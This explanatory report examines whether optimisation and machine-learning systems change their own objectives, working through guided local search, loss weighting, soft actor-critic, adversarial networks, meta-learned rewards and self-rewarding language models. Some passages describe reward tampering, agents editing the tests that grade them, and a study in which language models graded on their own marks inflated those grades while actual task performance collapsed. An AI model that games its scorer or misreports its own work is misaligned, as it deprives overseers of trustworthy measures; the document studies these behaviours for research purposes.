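# Do ordinary programs and machine learning systems change their own objective functions?

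## What an objective function is and what counts as changing it

An objective function is a rule that gives a number to each result a program might produce. Designers build the program to raise or lower that number. For example, a route planner lowers travel time, and a language model in training lowers a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. In machine learning, where programs improve by adjusting themselves to data, the objective determines what counts as improvement. Gershman (2025) infers from this in *Subjective functions* that wear and tear changes a robot over time but is not learning, because no measure of performance improves.

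Some people argue that programs already change their own objectives in ordinary operation, and that self-modification is therefore a normal feature of AI. They could cite Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which adjusted the formula it used to judge positions, or recent language-model agents that edit the tests meant to grade them. The inference adds little, however "self-modification" is defined. If it means any change a program makes to its own code, parameters or objective, the conclusion is true without the premise, because every learning system changes its parameters. If it means a change in what the program aims at, the conclusion only repeats the premise, so the premise is what needs to be examined.

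A more careful version of the claim doesn't mention objectives. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, write that machine learning "already contains constrained forms of self-modification", and they cite automated searches over network designs, as well as training schemes that evolve a model's settings along with its weights. They list five things a system might change, none of which is the objective: its update rule, the range of functions it can represent, its architecture, the computing substrate it runs on, and the filter that approves further changes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) also divides a self-modifying agent into five components, but includes the "reward or utility interface" among them. Whether changing an objective counts as self-modification therefore depends on which list one uses, which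 is a good reason to keep the two ideas separate.

### Loss, parameters and one step of training

Raschka's *What is the difference between a cost function and a loss function* treats "loss" and "cost" as synonyms for an objective that a program lowers, and "objective" as the general term, which also covers quantities a program raises, such as reward. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the system. Training is the phase in which a procedure adjusts those numbers to improve the objective's value, and operation is the use of the system afterwards.

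The smallest possible example has one parameter, w, and one data point. The model is y = wx, the point is (1, 2), and the loss is the squared error, (wx − 2)². With x = 1 this comes to (w − 2)². Start at w = 0, where the loss is 4. The slope of the loss at that spot is 2(w − 2) = −4, so a small increase in w will lower the loss. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, moves each parameter against the slope by the slope times a step size. With a step size of 0.1 the new value is

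w = 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4

and the loss drops to (0.4 − 2)² = 2.56. A second step takes w to 0.72 and the loss to about 1.64, and each further step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to w = 2. The parameter has changed twice. The formula (wx − 2)² has not changed at all, and if it had, there would be no sense in saying that the loss went from 4 to 2.56 to 1.64.

In another run, a line of the program replaces the 2 in the formula with a 3 after the first step. The slope at w = 0.4 is now −5.2, the next step lands on 0.92, and w moves towards 3. This counts as changing the objective because the running program has altered the function it optimises. Overwriting the data point (1, 2) with (1, 3) would also give 0.92, but would leave the way the program compares predictions with data unchanged. An observer who watched only w could not tell the two interventions apart. They differ in whether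 the formula or the data was changed, which matters a good deal in the later cases.

The plain step from 0 to 0.4 is self-modification in the broad sense. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) use a narrower sense that excludes the comparable case in reinforcement learning. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms, keep revising their estimates of how much reward each action will bring, so the action they take in a given situation changes as they learn. Everitt and colleagues still count such an algorithm as following a single policy, because they define a policy as the whole rule that determines the next action from the history of experience, and the learning is part of that rule.

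### The measure behind the measure

People minimise a model's training loss as a means to another goal. Someone who fits y = wx, for example, wants good predictions for points outside the training data. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, plots the error on the training data and the expected error on all data as separate curves, and their lowest points fall in different places. The working objective is the function a program is optimising at a given step. The outer criterion is the measure by which people judge the final result, and no step of the program rewrites it. For agents that edit themselves, Wang and colleagues add a utility that determines whether an edit is accepted, and they do not assume that it matches the loss.

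In reinforcement learning, the program is an agent that acts and then observes what follows. Its objective comes from a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome of its actions. The term "utility function" usually refers to the score for a whole history of actions and observations. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) expresses the usual utility as a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. It also describes a common arrangement, called preprogrammed, in which designers build the reward function before launch, by hand or from data, and nobody updates it while the agent runs.

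A reward function is an abstract rule, but something physical has to compute it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call that physical thing the implemented reward function in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and note that it is typically a computer program on a nearby machine. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. This report calls whatever does the counting the scorer, and uses the same word for any code, test, model or person that computes a system's score.

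### Four questions to put to any case

1. What changed: the parameters, the working objective, the outer criterion, or the scorer and its inputs?
2. Who changed it: a rule the designer wrote, or the system's own choice of action?
3. By what standard did the designer's rule or the system select the change?
4. Did the change happen in training or in operation?

Under the first question, the 2021 paper separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. In the grid world, an agent would tamper with the function if it edited the counting program to score rocks as diamonds, and with the inputs if it painted the rocks to fool the camera. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) still draws this distinction. Changing code is also different from changing the objective, since a program can rewrite its own instructions and still compute the same objective. *Surveying Safety-relevant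 AI Characteristics* asks separately whether a system can modify its own code and whether it can modify the system that generates its reward.

The 2016 model by Everitt and colleagues gives the second question an exact form. Each action in the model combines a move in the world with the utility function that the agent will use at the next step, so an agent keeps its current function by choosing it again. They illustrate this with a hypothetical chess agent that plays by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface accepts a command that resets the agent's utility to a constant 1, and the agent sends it, although nobody planned that change. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) draws a similar boundary between learning that an agent directs for itself and learning that a human-programmed mechanism imposes from outside. The boundary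 is not perfectly clean, because people also wrote the code that produces an agent's choices. But one can usually establish whether the designers specified a particular change and its trigger, or whether the system picked it from many options for its expected results.

People tend to skip the third question, but its answer often decides a case. In the framework of Wang and colleagues, an edit takes effect only when a proof shows that it raises the agent's present utility, so the agent uses its existing standard to judge any change to that standard. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an advanced AI that repairs its flaws will repair whatever it currently counts as a flaw.

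In Gershman's proposal, an agent selects its own reward function. In the simplest version, it does this by picking a goal state that gives a reward of 1 on arrival, with 0 everywhere else. A higher-level function ranks the possible goals, roughly by how much better than expected the agent is likely to do in pursuing them. Once the agent has learned to reach a goal reliably, it no longer does better than expected, so the goal drops in the ranking and another replaces it. The working objective therefore changes repeatedly, while the ranking function keeps the same form. Gershman also points out that one can rewrite this two-level design as a single ordinary decision problem by treating the current goal as part of the agent's situation. He keeps two levels because the agent then has a much smaller problem to solve once it has fixed on a goal, and because the arrangement resembles human psychology,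 but neither reason shows that the one-level description is false.

In the usual picture, a model's parameters change during training and stay frozen during operation. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) calls large language models "fundamentally static" for this reason, and *EvoTest* (2025) describes most current agents as running on configurations that people design by hand and that stay fixed after deployment. The survey covers the exceptions, agents that revise their parameters, stored context, tools or architecture based on experience, and it treats full autonomy in this as an aspiration rather than the norm. In its formal definition, a utility function scores each successive version of the agent, and that function is not among the parts the agent may revise. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise keeps the model weights and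 reward fixed while the agent rewrites its prompts, tools and code. Deployed systems may not respect these definitions, but the definitions show that researchers can study extensive self-modification without any change of objective.

### Four thermostats

An ordinary thermostat turns a heater on below 20°C and off above it. Its objective, if it has one, is to keep the room close to that temperature. Switching the heater changes the room's temperature but not the thermostat's rule, so the four questions don't apply.

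A second thermostat, such as Google's Nest, learns how long the house takes to heat. In Google's example, a home is scheduled to reach 21°C at 7 a.m., and the device might start heating at 6, depending on the weather and what it has learned about how quickly the house warms. The learning is a parameter update made during operation under a rule the designers wrote. The update is selected because it gets the room to the target on time, and it leaves the target at 21°C.

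The third kind shifts the target after the user's adjustments. This gives real support to the claim that programs change their objectives, because the target is part of the function that the controller acts to reduce, just as the 2 is part of (wx − 2)². Earlier Nest models do this through a feature called Auto-Schedule. According to Google, the device starts recording the temperatures people choose on its first day, and after about a week it responds only to a pattern of at least two similar changes. A short table determines the response. If someone makes the same change on two consecutive weekdays, the new temperature applies to every weekday, but if they make it on two consecutive Mondays, it applies only to Mondays. Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* adds that the feature uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once.

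According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the fourth-generation model can also change the timing of night-time temperatures and add energy-saving temperatures, using a motion sensor or the location of the resident's phone. The resident can let it make these changes automatically, ask to approve each one, turn the feature off, or erase what it has learned.

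The program does change its working objective as it runs, by a rule that Google wrote. The standard is comfort and energy saving, as far as the device can infer them from the household's behaviour, and no step of the program rewrites that standard. The working objective could also be described as constant, because the function was always the gap between the room's temperature and whatever the schedule lists for this hour, and only an entry in the schedule changed. This is Gershman's rewriting again, and it is just as legitimate here. The two descriptions agree on every event inside the device and differ only in which function they call the objective.

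In the fourth thermostat, the heater blows warm air onto the device's own sensor. The sensor reads 20°C while the room is at 16°C, so the heater shuts off. The target and formula are intact, but the input is wrong. If an installer mounted the sensor in a bad place, the device is faulty, but nothing selected the error. Suppose instead that the thermostat has a controller that can aim its vents, rather than a simple switch, and the controller points one at the sensor because doing so closes the measured gap fastest. The controller has then selected the action that falsifies the reading. This is score tampering, which means altering the scorer, its inputs or its records instead of doing the task.

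### Three views

One view is that objective change is routine, because optimisation methods, training procedures, and systems that learn or grade their own reward all replace the function they are working on. A second view is that the designer still sets the objective, having written those replacements in advance to serve a criterion that the program never changes. A third view is that a capable agent would keep its objective even if it could change it, because a future self with different aims would do less to achieve its present ones. Omohundro (2008) expects almost all goal-seeking systems to protect their utility functions. Hibbard (2011) argues in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to.

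Supporters of the first two views can agree about everything a thermostat that moves its own target does and still disagree about whether its objective is the current target or the comfort of the household. The view that agents would protect their objectives is instead about what a system would do if changing its objective were one of its available actions, so it is compatible with any amount of change written in by a designer. An agent that knowingly and freely replaced its own objective would be evidence against this view, whereas no further fact about the thermostat would settle the disagreement between the first two.

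## The case that objective change is routine in optimisation and training

The best evidence for the first view comes from well-known algorithms that replace the function they are optimising partway through a run, much as a line of code swapped the 2 in (wx − 2)² for a 3. This matters in practice when it reverses an ordering, so that result A scores better than result B at one step and worse at a later one. Adding 5 to every score would also change the function, but it wouldn't change any decisions. Four methods in current use reverse orderings, though some support the claim better than others.

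### Guided local search

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Local search begins with any tour, tries small alterations, and keeps those that shorten it. It stops when no single alteration makes the tour shorter. The result is called a local minimum, and it is not necessarily the shortest tour overall.

Voudouris and Tsang (1999), in *Guided Local Search and Its Application to the Traveling Salesman Problem*, get the search out of local minima by changing the function it minimises. If g(s) is the length of tour s, the search works on

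h(s) = g(s) + λ × Σ pᵢ Iᵢ(s)

Each i is a feature that a tour may or may not have, such as going directly from city A to city B. Iᵢ(s) is 1 if the tour has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, pᵢ is the penalty on that feature, and λ sets how heavily penalties count against length. All penalties start at 0, so h and g agree until the search first gets stuck. The program then computes a utility for each feature of the tour it is stuck on:

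utility = cᵢ / (1 + pᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the feature's cost, which for a leg of a tour can be its length. The program adds 1 to the penalty of the feature with the highest utility, or of every feature tied for highest, and then resumes local search from the same tour under the new h.

Suppose the search is stuck on a tour of length 20, with legs of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. No leg has a penalty yet, so each leg's utility equals its length, and the program gives the leg of 6 a penalty of 1. With λ = 3, the tour's h rises from 20 to 23. A neighbouring tour of length 22 does not use that leg, so its h is still 22. Moving to it raises g but lowers h, so the search makes the move. One more move then leads to a tour of length 18, which also avoids the penalised leg and which the search could not have reached from the original tour in one move. If the search got stuck on the original tour again, the leg of 6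 would have a utility of only 6/2 = 3, so the program would penalise the leg of 5 instead.

Throughout the run, the program records its best tour by g. It stores the tour of 20, skips the tour of 22 because it is longer, then stores the tour of 18 and returns it at the end. Voudouris, Tsang and Alsheddy (2010), in *Guided Local Search*, tell programmers to use the actual objective in every operation that stores or looks for a best solution. They also point out that a program searching on h can evaluate a tour that would be a new record by g and fail to notice it, so they suggest checking g for every tour the search evaluates, as well as for those it accepts. The program could not miss a record in this way if h and g were the same function.

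The program can also set λ, the strength of its own penalties. For several kinds of problem, Voudouris and colleagues recommend computing λ after the first local minimum, as the tour's length divided by its number of features, times a constant α that the user chooses. In the example, the length per leg is 20/5 = 4, so α = 0.75 gives the λ of 3.

People who developed or extended the method describe it much as supporters of the first view would. Voudouris and Tsang write that the augmented function "replaces the objective function of the problem during the search process". *GDBA Revisited* (2025), which applies the method to problems that several agents solve jointly, describes it as "modifying the problem's objective landscape". But some modifications have no effect. Once all the legs in a region carry the same penalty, the penalties cancel out, because each alteration swaps some legs for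 an equal number of others.

Guided local search is still in use. Google's documentation for its optimisation software, OR-Tools, describes it as "generally the most efficient metaheuristic for vehicle routing". A metaheuristic is a method that steers another search method. Researchers also use guided local search to test language models that design algorithms. In *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026), a language model supplies a table of numbers that replaces cᵢ in the utility rule. *Directing to Diversify* (2026) treats the rule for updating penalties as something for a model to improve. The delivery-route procedure in *LLM-Driven Joint Evolution of Coupled Heuristics Components for Routing Optimization* (2026) keeps the 1999 arrangement of searching on penalised distances and saving the best route by the original distances. A person therefore no longer has to write the rule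 that changes the objective, but the search still only applies the rule it is given.

Changing the objective is a common way for a program to leave a local minimum, but it is one of several. *TIDE* (2026) contrasts guided local search with a knowledge-guided variant that minimises the original cost until it gets stuck, disturbs the tour itself, and then minimises the same cost again.

### Learned loss weights

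Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained a single network to do three things with an image: label each pixel by type of object, separate one object from another, and estimate how far away each pixel is. Each task has its own loss. The usual method was to add the losses together with weights that someone chose by hand, but the results depended heavily on those weights, and one trial could take days. Kendall and colleagues instead let training set the weights. For a task that predicts a quantity, such as distance, the loss L becomes

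L / (2σ²) + log σ

where σ is an extra number that gradient descent adjusts along with the network's parameters. Raising σ reduces the task's weight, 1/(2σ²), but it also raises log σ.

With L = 4, the expression is 2/σ² + log σ. It equals 2 at σ = 1, about 1.19 at σ = 2, and about 1.51 at σ = 4. Its slope, −4/σ³ + 1/σ, is zero when σ² = 4, so the best σ is 2. In general, the best σ² equals L. Without the log term, the program could shrink its loss towards zero by raising σ, without improving the network's predictions. The loss would be 0.5 at σ = 2, 0.02 at σ = 10, and 0.0002 at σ = 100. Kendall and colleagues warn of the same failure in a plain weighted sum, where learned weights would "quickly converge to zero".

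The changing weights can reverse which of two versions of a network is better. Suppose version A has losses of 3 and 1.5 on two tasks, and version B has losses of 4 and 1. At σ = 1 for both tasks, each weight is 1/2, so the totals are 2.25 for A and 2.5 for B, and A is better. (These totals leave out the log terms, which add the same amount to both versions.) If σ for the first, harder task then rises to 2, its weight falls to 1/8. The totals become 1.125 for A and 1 for B, so B is better.

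Even so, this is the weakest of the four cases. The complete formula, as a function of the network's parameters and the σs together, never changes during training, and gradient descent moves the σs to lower the same total as everything else. One can even remove them by algebra. Putting σ² = L back into the formula gives

1/2 + (1/2) log L

so a program that always kept each σ at its best value would just be lowering the sum of the logarithms of the losses, which is a fixed function. Real training only approximates this, because σ takes time to catch up as L falls. But the algebra makes it natural to treat σ as a parameter rather than as a change of objective. The penalties in guided local search are different, because the program does not choose them to lower h. Adding one raised h from 20 to 23.

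Treating σ as a parameter can still cause problems. *CITYMPC* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how radio signals travel through cities, uses learned weights for seven tasks because tuning them by hand would be impractical. It reports a known failure of the method, called task abandonment. It therefore checks the learned weights after training and excludes any run in which the σ for one particular task ends above 0.001.

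The technique is widely used. *OCH3R* (2026) uses it to balance five tasks when reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, and *Adaptive Self-Supervised Surface-Related Multiple Suppression* (2026) uses it to remove unwanted echoes from seismic recordings. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) teaches it as a way to train networks that must satisfy physical equations.

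### The temperature in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers often use to train robots. It rewards an agent for succeeding at a task and also for acting as randomly as it can, because random behaviour leads the agent to explore. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) adds a bonus αH to the reward r at each step. H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, a measure of its randomness, and the temperature α sets how much entropy counts relative to the reward.

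It is hard to choose α by hand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but here it halves the relative value of randomness. The rewards that an agent earns also grow as it improves, so a temperature that suits the start of training may not suit the end. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore fix a target entropy H̄ and let the program adjust α by gradient descent on

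J(α) = E[−α log π(a|s) − αH̄]

where π(a|s) is the probability density that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and E takes the average over the policy's actions. The average of −log π(a|s) is the entropy H, so J(α) equals α(H − H̄) and its slope is H − H̄. If the agent acts more randomly than the target, the slope is positive and α falls. If it acts less randomly, α rises.

The usual target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running task. (Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous.) Suppose the current entropy is −4. The slope is then 2, and with a step size of 0.01, α drops by 0.02 per step. If the entropy stayed at −4, five steps would take α from 0.20 to 0.10. Now compare a precise way of moving, with a reward of 10 and an entropy of −7, with a looser one that has a reward of 9.5 and an entropy of −4.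 The looser movement scores higher at α = 0.20, by 8.7 to 8.6, but the precise one scores higher at α = 0.10, by 9.3 to 9.1.

The reward function and the target entropy stay the same while this happens. Haarnoja and colleagues derive the temperature from a problem with a constant objective, which is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average entropy at or above H̄. In that problem, α is the weight of the penalty for falling short of the required randomness, and the program is finding the right weight. The procedure does not match the original problem exactly. The usual proof that such a procedure converges assumes convexity, which neural networks violate, as Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that it worked well on every simulated task they tried.

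Robotics researchers still use the method, and they set limits on how far the temperature can move. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trains an underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline with a target entropy of −1.8, and keeps the temperature, α, at or above 0.018. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) reports that automatic adjustment made training more stable and improved the final performance of legged robots. The recipe in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) also updates the temperature during training.

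### Adversarial losses

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise z into an image G(z), and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. They share the function

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. In the 2014 experiments the program alternated between one update of the discriminator and one of the generator.

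Since D appears in the generator's loss, every update to the discriminator changes the function that the generator's next update lowers. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the generator's poor images, so log(1 − D(G(z))) becomes almost flat and the generator learns very little. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest lowering −log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a steeper slope when the generator is doing badly.

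For example, suppose the generator produces a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, and the discriminator gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 of being real. The generator's losses are then 0.92 and 1.61. After an update, the discriminator gives the same two pictures probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, so the losses become 2.30 and 1.20. The generator's parameters haven't changed, but the dog now has the lower loss instead of the cat.

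The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes these networks as "no longer the frontier paradigm" in image generation, but still relevant to industry when an image must be generated in one step. Diffusion models, which have largely replaced them, build an image over many steps, but an adversarial loss can train a diffusion model to generate one in a single step. *SeedVR2* (2025) does this for video restoration, and *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several similar methods for generating video. *ROAD* (2026) uses an adversarial loss alone on the image model SDXL. It measures the results by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values being better. It reports a score of 11.03, the best in its comparison.

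### Whether only the working objective moves

Applied to the four methods, the sorting questions give these answers:

| Method | What changes | Who changes it | Standard for the change | When | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided local search | Penalties in h | A penalty rule | High cost, few earlier penalties | Operation | Tour length g |
| Learned loss weights | Each task's σ | Gradient descent | A lower combined loss | Training | The combined formula |
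| Soft actor-critic | Temperature α | Gradient descent on J(α) | Distance from the target entropy | Training | Reward function and target entropy |
| Adversarial networks | The discriminator, and so the generator's loss | Gradient descent | Telling real images from generated ones | Training | Training data and both loss formulas |

None of these programs chooses its new objective by predicting what each of several options would lead to. Guided local search is the only one that changes its objective while doing the job a user gave it. The other three stop changing their objectives when training ends, and running the finished generator requires neither the discriminator nor its loss.

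Critics object that only the working objective changes. A delivery company that runs guided local search wants a short route throughout, whatever penalties the search adds, and it receives the best route found, as measured by g. The last column of the table lists a fixed criterion like this for every method, and those who hold the second view base a general argument on these criteria.

Supporters of the first view can answer that the working objective determines the program's next step. Anyone who tried to predict the search from g alone would wrongly expect it to reject the tour of 22. They can also argue that finding an unchanging function doesn't show that a particular program kept its objective, because Gershman's one-level rewriting produces such a function for any objective that changes by a rule.

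Their best reply uses adversarial networks. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks explains that each network's loss depends on the other's parameters, which it cannot change, so the process is simpler to describe as a game than as an optimisation problem. A solution is a point at which neither network can lower its own loss by slightly changing its own parameters. When the generator uses −log D(G(z)) as its loss, the game "cannot be described with a single value function". In guided local search, a critic can point to g, which the program computes and uses to choose its answer, but in this version of adversarial training the two networks are not jointly lowering or raising any one function.

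A critic can respond that the process still has a fixed end point, but this has been proved only for an ideal case. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator ends up reproducing the distribution of the training data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, and they say that switching to −log D(G(z)) does not change this end point. Their proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at each step. The tutorial adds that these results depend on convexity, so they do not apply to the networks people actually train. In practice, people judge the finished generator by measures outside the losses, and these measures can disagree. When *ROAD* applied its method to a different image model, SD3.5-M, the Fréchet inception distance was much better than that of competing methods, but the scores for human preference were slightly worse.

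The reply therefore refutes the claim that every training run has one fixed function that it is really optimising. A critic can still say that the fixed criterion belongs to the people who judge the images, and in adversarial training it could not belong to anything else.

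## The case that objective change is routine in systems that learn or grade their own reward

In guided local search and soft actor-critic, people wrote the formula that changes the objective, and the program supplies only the numbers that go into it. The view that objective change is routine has stronger examples in systems whose own experience or output produces the objective. Some of these systems learn the function they then optimise. Others, mostly language models, grade their own answers and train on the grades. All of them still have something that people fixed in advance, ranging from a full measure of success to just a rule for counting votes, and the results depend heavily on what people fixed.

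### Meta-gradients and learned rewards

Systems that learn an objective often use meta-gradients. An inner update improves the system's performance on a learned objective, whose adjustable parameters are called η (eta). An outer update then changes η so that the inner updates produce better results on a second measure, which the program cannot change.

The model with one parameter, w, is enough to show both updates. Let the inner loss be (w − η)² and the outer loss (w − 2)². With a step size of 0.1, the inner update gives

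w′ = w − 0.1 × 2(w − η) = 0.8w + 0.2η

Raising η slightly therefore raises w′ by a fifth as much. By the chain rule, the slope of the outer loss with respect to η is

2(w′ − 2) × 0.2

This slope is the meta-gradient. The outer update moves η against it, here with a step size of 1. If w starts at 0 and η at 1, the first four rounds go as follows:

| Round | η during the inner update | w afterwards | w if η were always 2 |
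|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2.32 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.77 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

The learned objective does worse at first because η starts in the wrong place. By round 4 it has moved w further than a target of 2 would have, since a target above 2 moves w toward 2 faster. Later w overshoots, η falls again, and both settle at 2. Because the objective changes, the inner loss is lower at w = 2 than at w = 2.5 in round 1 but higher in round 4.

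*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) uses this method to learn a reward function. The agent plays Atari video games, and its extrinsic reward is the change in the game's score. A second network inside the agent adds an intrinsic reward for each action. The inner update trains the agent's policy on a weighted sum of the two rewards, while the outer update trains the second network on the game score alone. Zheng and colleagues deliberately allow intrinsic rewards that change which policy is best, because an agent with limited memory and data may get a higher score if it pursues something other than the score.

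Across 15 Atari games and a few simulated robot tasks, the learned intrinsic reward improved results in most cases. The Atari comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Zheng and colleagues plotted its best results from a search over two extra settings, while the ordinary agent used standard settings. They write that the intrinsic rewards "serve only to influence the change in policy parameters", and they don't claim that the agent acquires a new purpose. The intrinsic reward changes during training, but the experimenters fixed the game score as the measure of success.

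### An objective that changes throughout a run

Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) went further in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* and let the program learn most of its objective. They state the first view more directly than most researchers have, describing their algorithm, FRODO, as one that "allows RL agents to learn their own objective during online interactions with their environment".

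Many reinforcement learning algorithms train an agent to predict future reward by moving each prediction towards a target. A common target is the reward just received plus a discounted version of the agent's prediction for the next situation. The formula for the target largely determines what the algorithm optimises. In FRODO, a second neural network computes the target from the agent's recent experience. After the agent makes five updates towards these learned targets, the program evaluates it on new experience with a standard, hand-written loss. The program then adjusts the second network's parameters using the meta-gradient, which is the gradient of that loss through all five updates.

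The first test was Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling pellet. Each inner update covered only three moves, and looking three moves ahead is not enough to play Catch perfectly. FRODO still reached a perfect average score, which required learning to use the agent's own predictions in its targets, a technique called bootstrapping that people normally build in. In a second test, the agent had to predict rewards, one of which switched between 0 and −1 every 960 time steps. FRODO predicted more accurately than TD(λ), a standard algorithm, did at any of the six settings that Xu and colleagues tried.

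In tests on 57 Atari games, with an agent trained on each for 16 billion frames, FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA, a strong hand-designed algorithm, but eventually overtook its median score. In eight games where the gap between FRODO's learned target and the hand-written one was measured, the gap varied during training and followed a different pattern in each game. The two targets stayed close throughout only in Pong. This is good evidence that the working objective changes, and the Atari scores suggest that learning it can improve performance.

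But the method worked only with restrictions. Agents did poorly in all eight games when the second network produced the entire loss instead of just a target. Performance also dropped significantly without an extra term that pushed successive targets to agree. Xu and colleagues wrote that term and the outer loss, and FRODO cannot change either formula. The learned objective changes during training, but this kind of training has no natural end, so if someone deployed such an agent and let it keep learning, its objective would keep changing.

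### Learning rules discovered by many agents

*disco rl*, the web page for the *Nature* paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), describes a much larger version of the idea. FRODO learns an objective for a single agent within a single run, whereas this system uses a large population of agents that share one network, called a meta-network. Each agent plays in its own environment. The meta-network defines the loss for each agent's policy and predictions, including some predictions that the designers gave no meaning. Its parameters start out random, so at first it is a random learning rule. The program estimates how well the agents perform and uses meta-gradients to adjust the meta-network.

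Oh and colleagues call the result DiscoRL. They discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. For a second version, Disco103, they added those collections to the training set. They then tested both versions on three other environments, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules beat or competed with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that discovery worked better with more environments and more varied ones. The predictions without assigned meanings carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards.

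A small follow-up suggests that these results depend on scale. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) applied the discovery procedure to 16 games generated by random neural networks. The resulting rule trained better agents than a random rule did on all 26 games he tested. However, DQN, a hand-designed algorithm, beat it on all six human-designed games. The released Disco103 rule beat DQN on only two of those six. Gaspard's agents were far smaller than those for which Oh and colleagues designed the rule, and trained for much less time, so this does not contradict their benchmark results. Gaspard used about 225 million steps of experience for discovery, while Disco57 took about 34 billion to reach its best reported form.

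In all this work, the experimenters choose the environments and the rewards that count as success, and the objective changes during discovery. Afterwards they freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) shows that some change continues even then, because Disco103 also has a memory, a set of internal numbers that change as an agent learns. Two agents with the same recent experience can therefore receive different updates from the same frozen rule if their earlier histories differ.

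To test whether this memory matters, Luo trained agents on Catch with the game's rewards multiplied by various factors, and in some runs reset the memory to zero after every update. Agents learned the game well at factors from a thousandth to a thousand when the memory was kept, but only at factors from 1 to a thousand when it was reset. The memory therefore affects what agents can learn. Whether its revisions also count as changes of objective depends on how the system is described, as it did with the thermostat's schedule.

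Language models can also write reward functions as ordinary code. *Eureka* (Ma et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a simulated robot task and the source code of its environment, and asked for reward functions in Python. It trained a robot controller on each candidate function, measured the results with a task score that people had fixed beforehand, and sent the results to GPT-4, which wrote new candidates. This has the same two-level arrangement, but a language model makes the outer change by rewriting code instead of following a gradient. The reward code changes between training runs, and the finished controller doesn't need it.

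### Models that grade their own answers

Some language models are trained on scores they give their own answers, whereas a game score doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own play. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a model write several answers to each prompt and score them against a written rubric. They trained the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers, then used the new version to write and score the next batch. The rubric and the initial human-written examples stayed the same, but because the model did the scoring, each round of training could change how the next round ranked the same two answers, which is a change of objective during training.

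Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what a model learns when its own grade is its entire reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. They argue that it should be expected when some action always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that chooses honest work at any step then gives up at least 1 − r in reward, however heavily it weighs the future, because the manipulating action will also be available at every later step. A model that receives its own grade as reward always has such an action, because it can give itself full marks.

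They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions. In the Control condition, the model only did the task, and its reward came from an external score. In the Honest condition, it also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, its grade for itself was the reward. Since the Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, any difference in their results should come from the link between grade and reward.

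The largest effect was on summaries. Under Selfgrade, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score was near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under Control. The gap between average grade and average external score, which Africa and Ting call grade inflation, was about 0.92. The gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clearer. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so inflation did not always mean abandoning the task.

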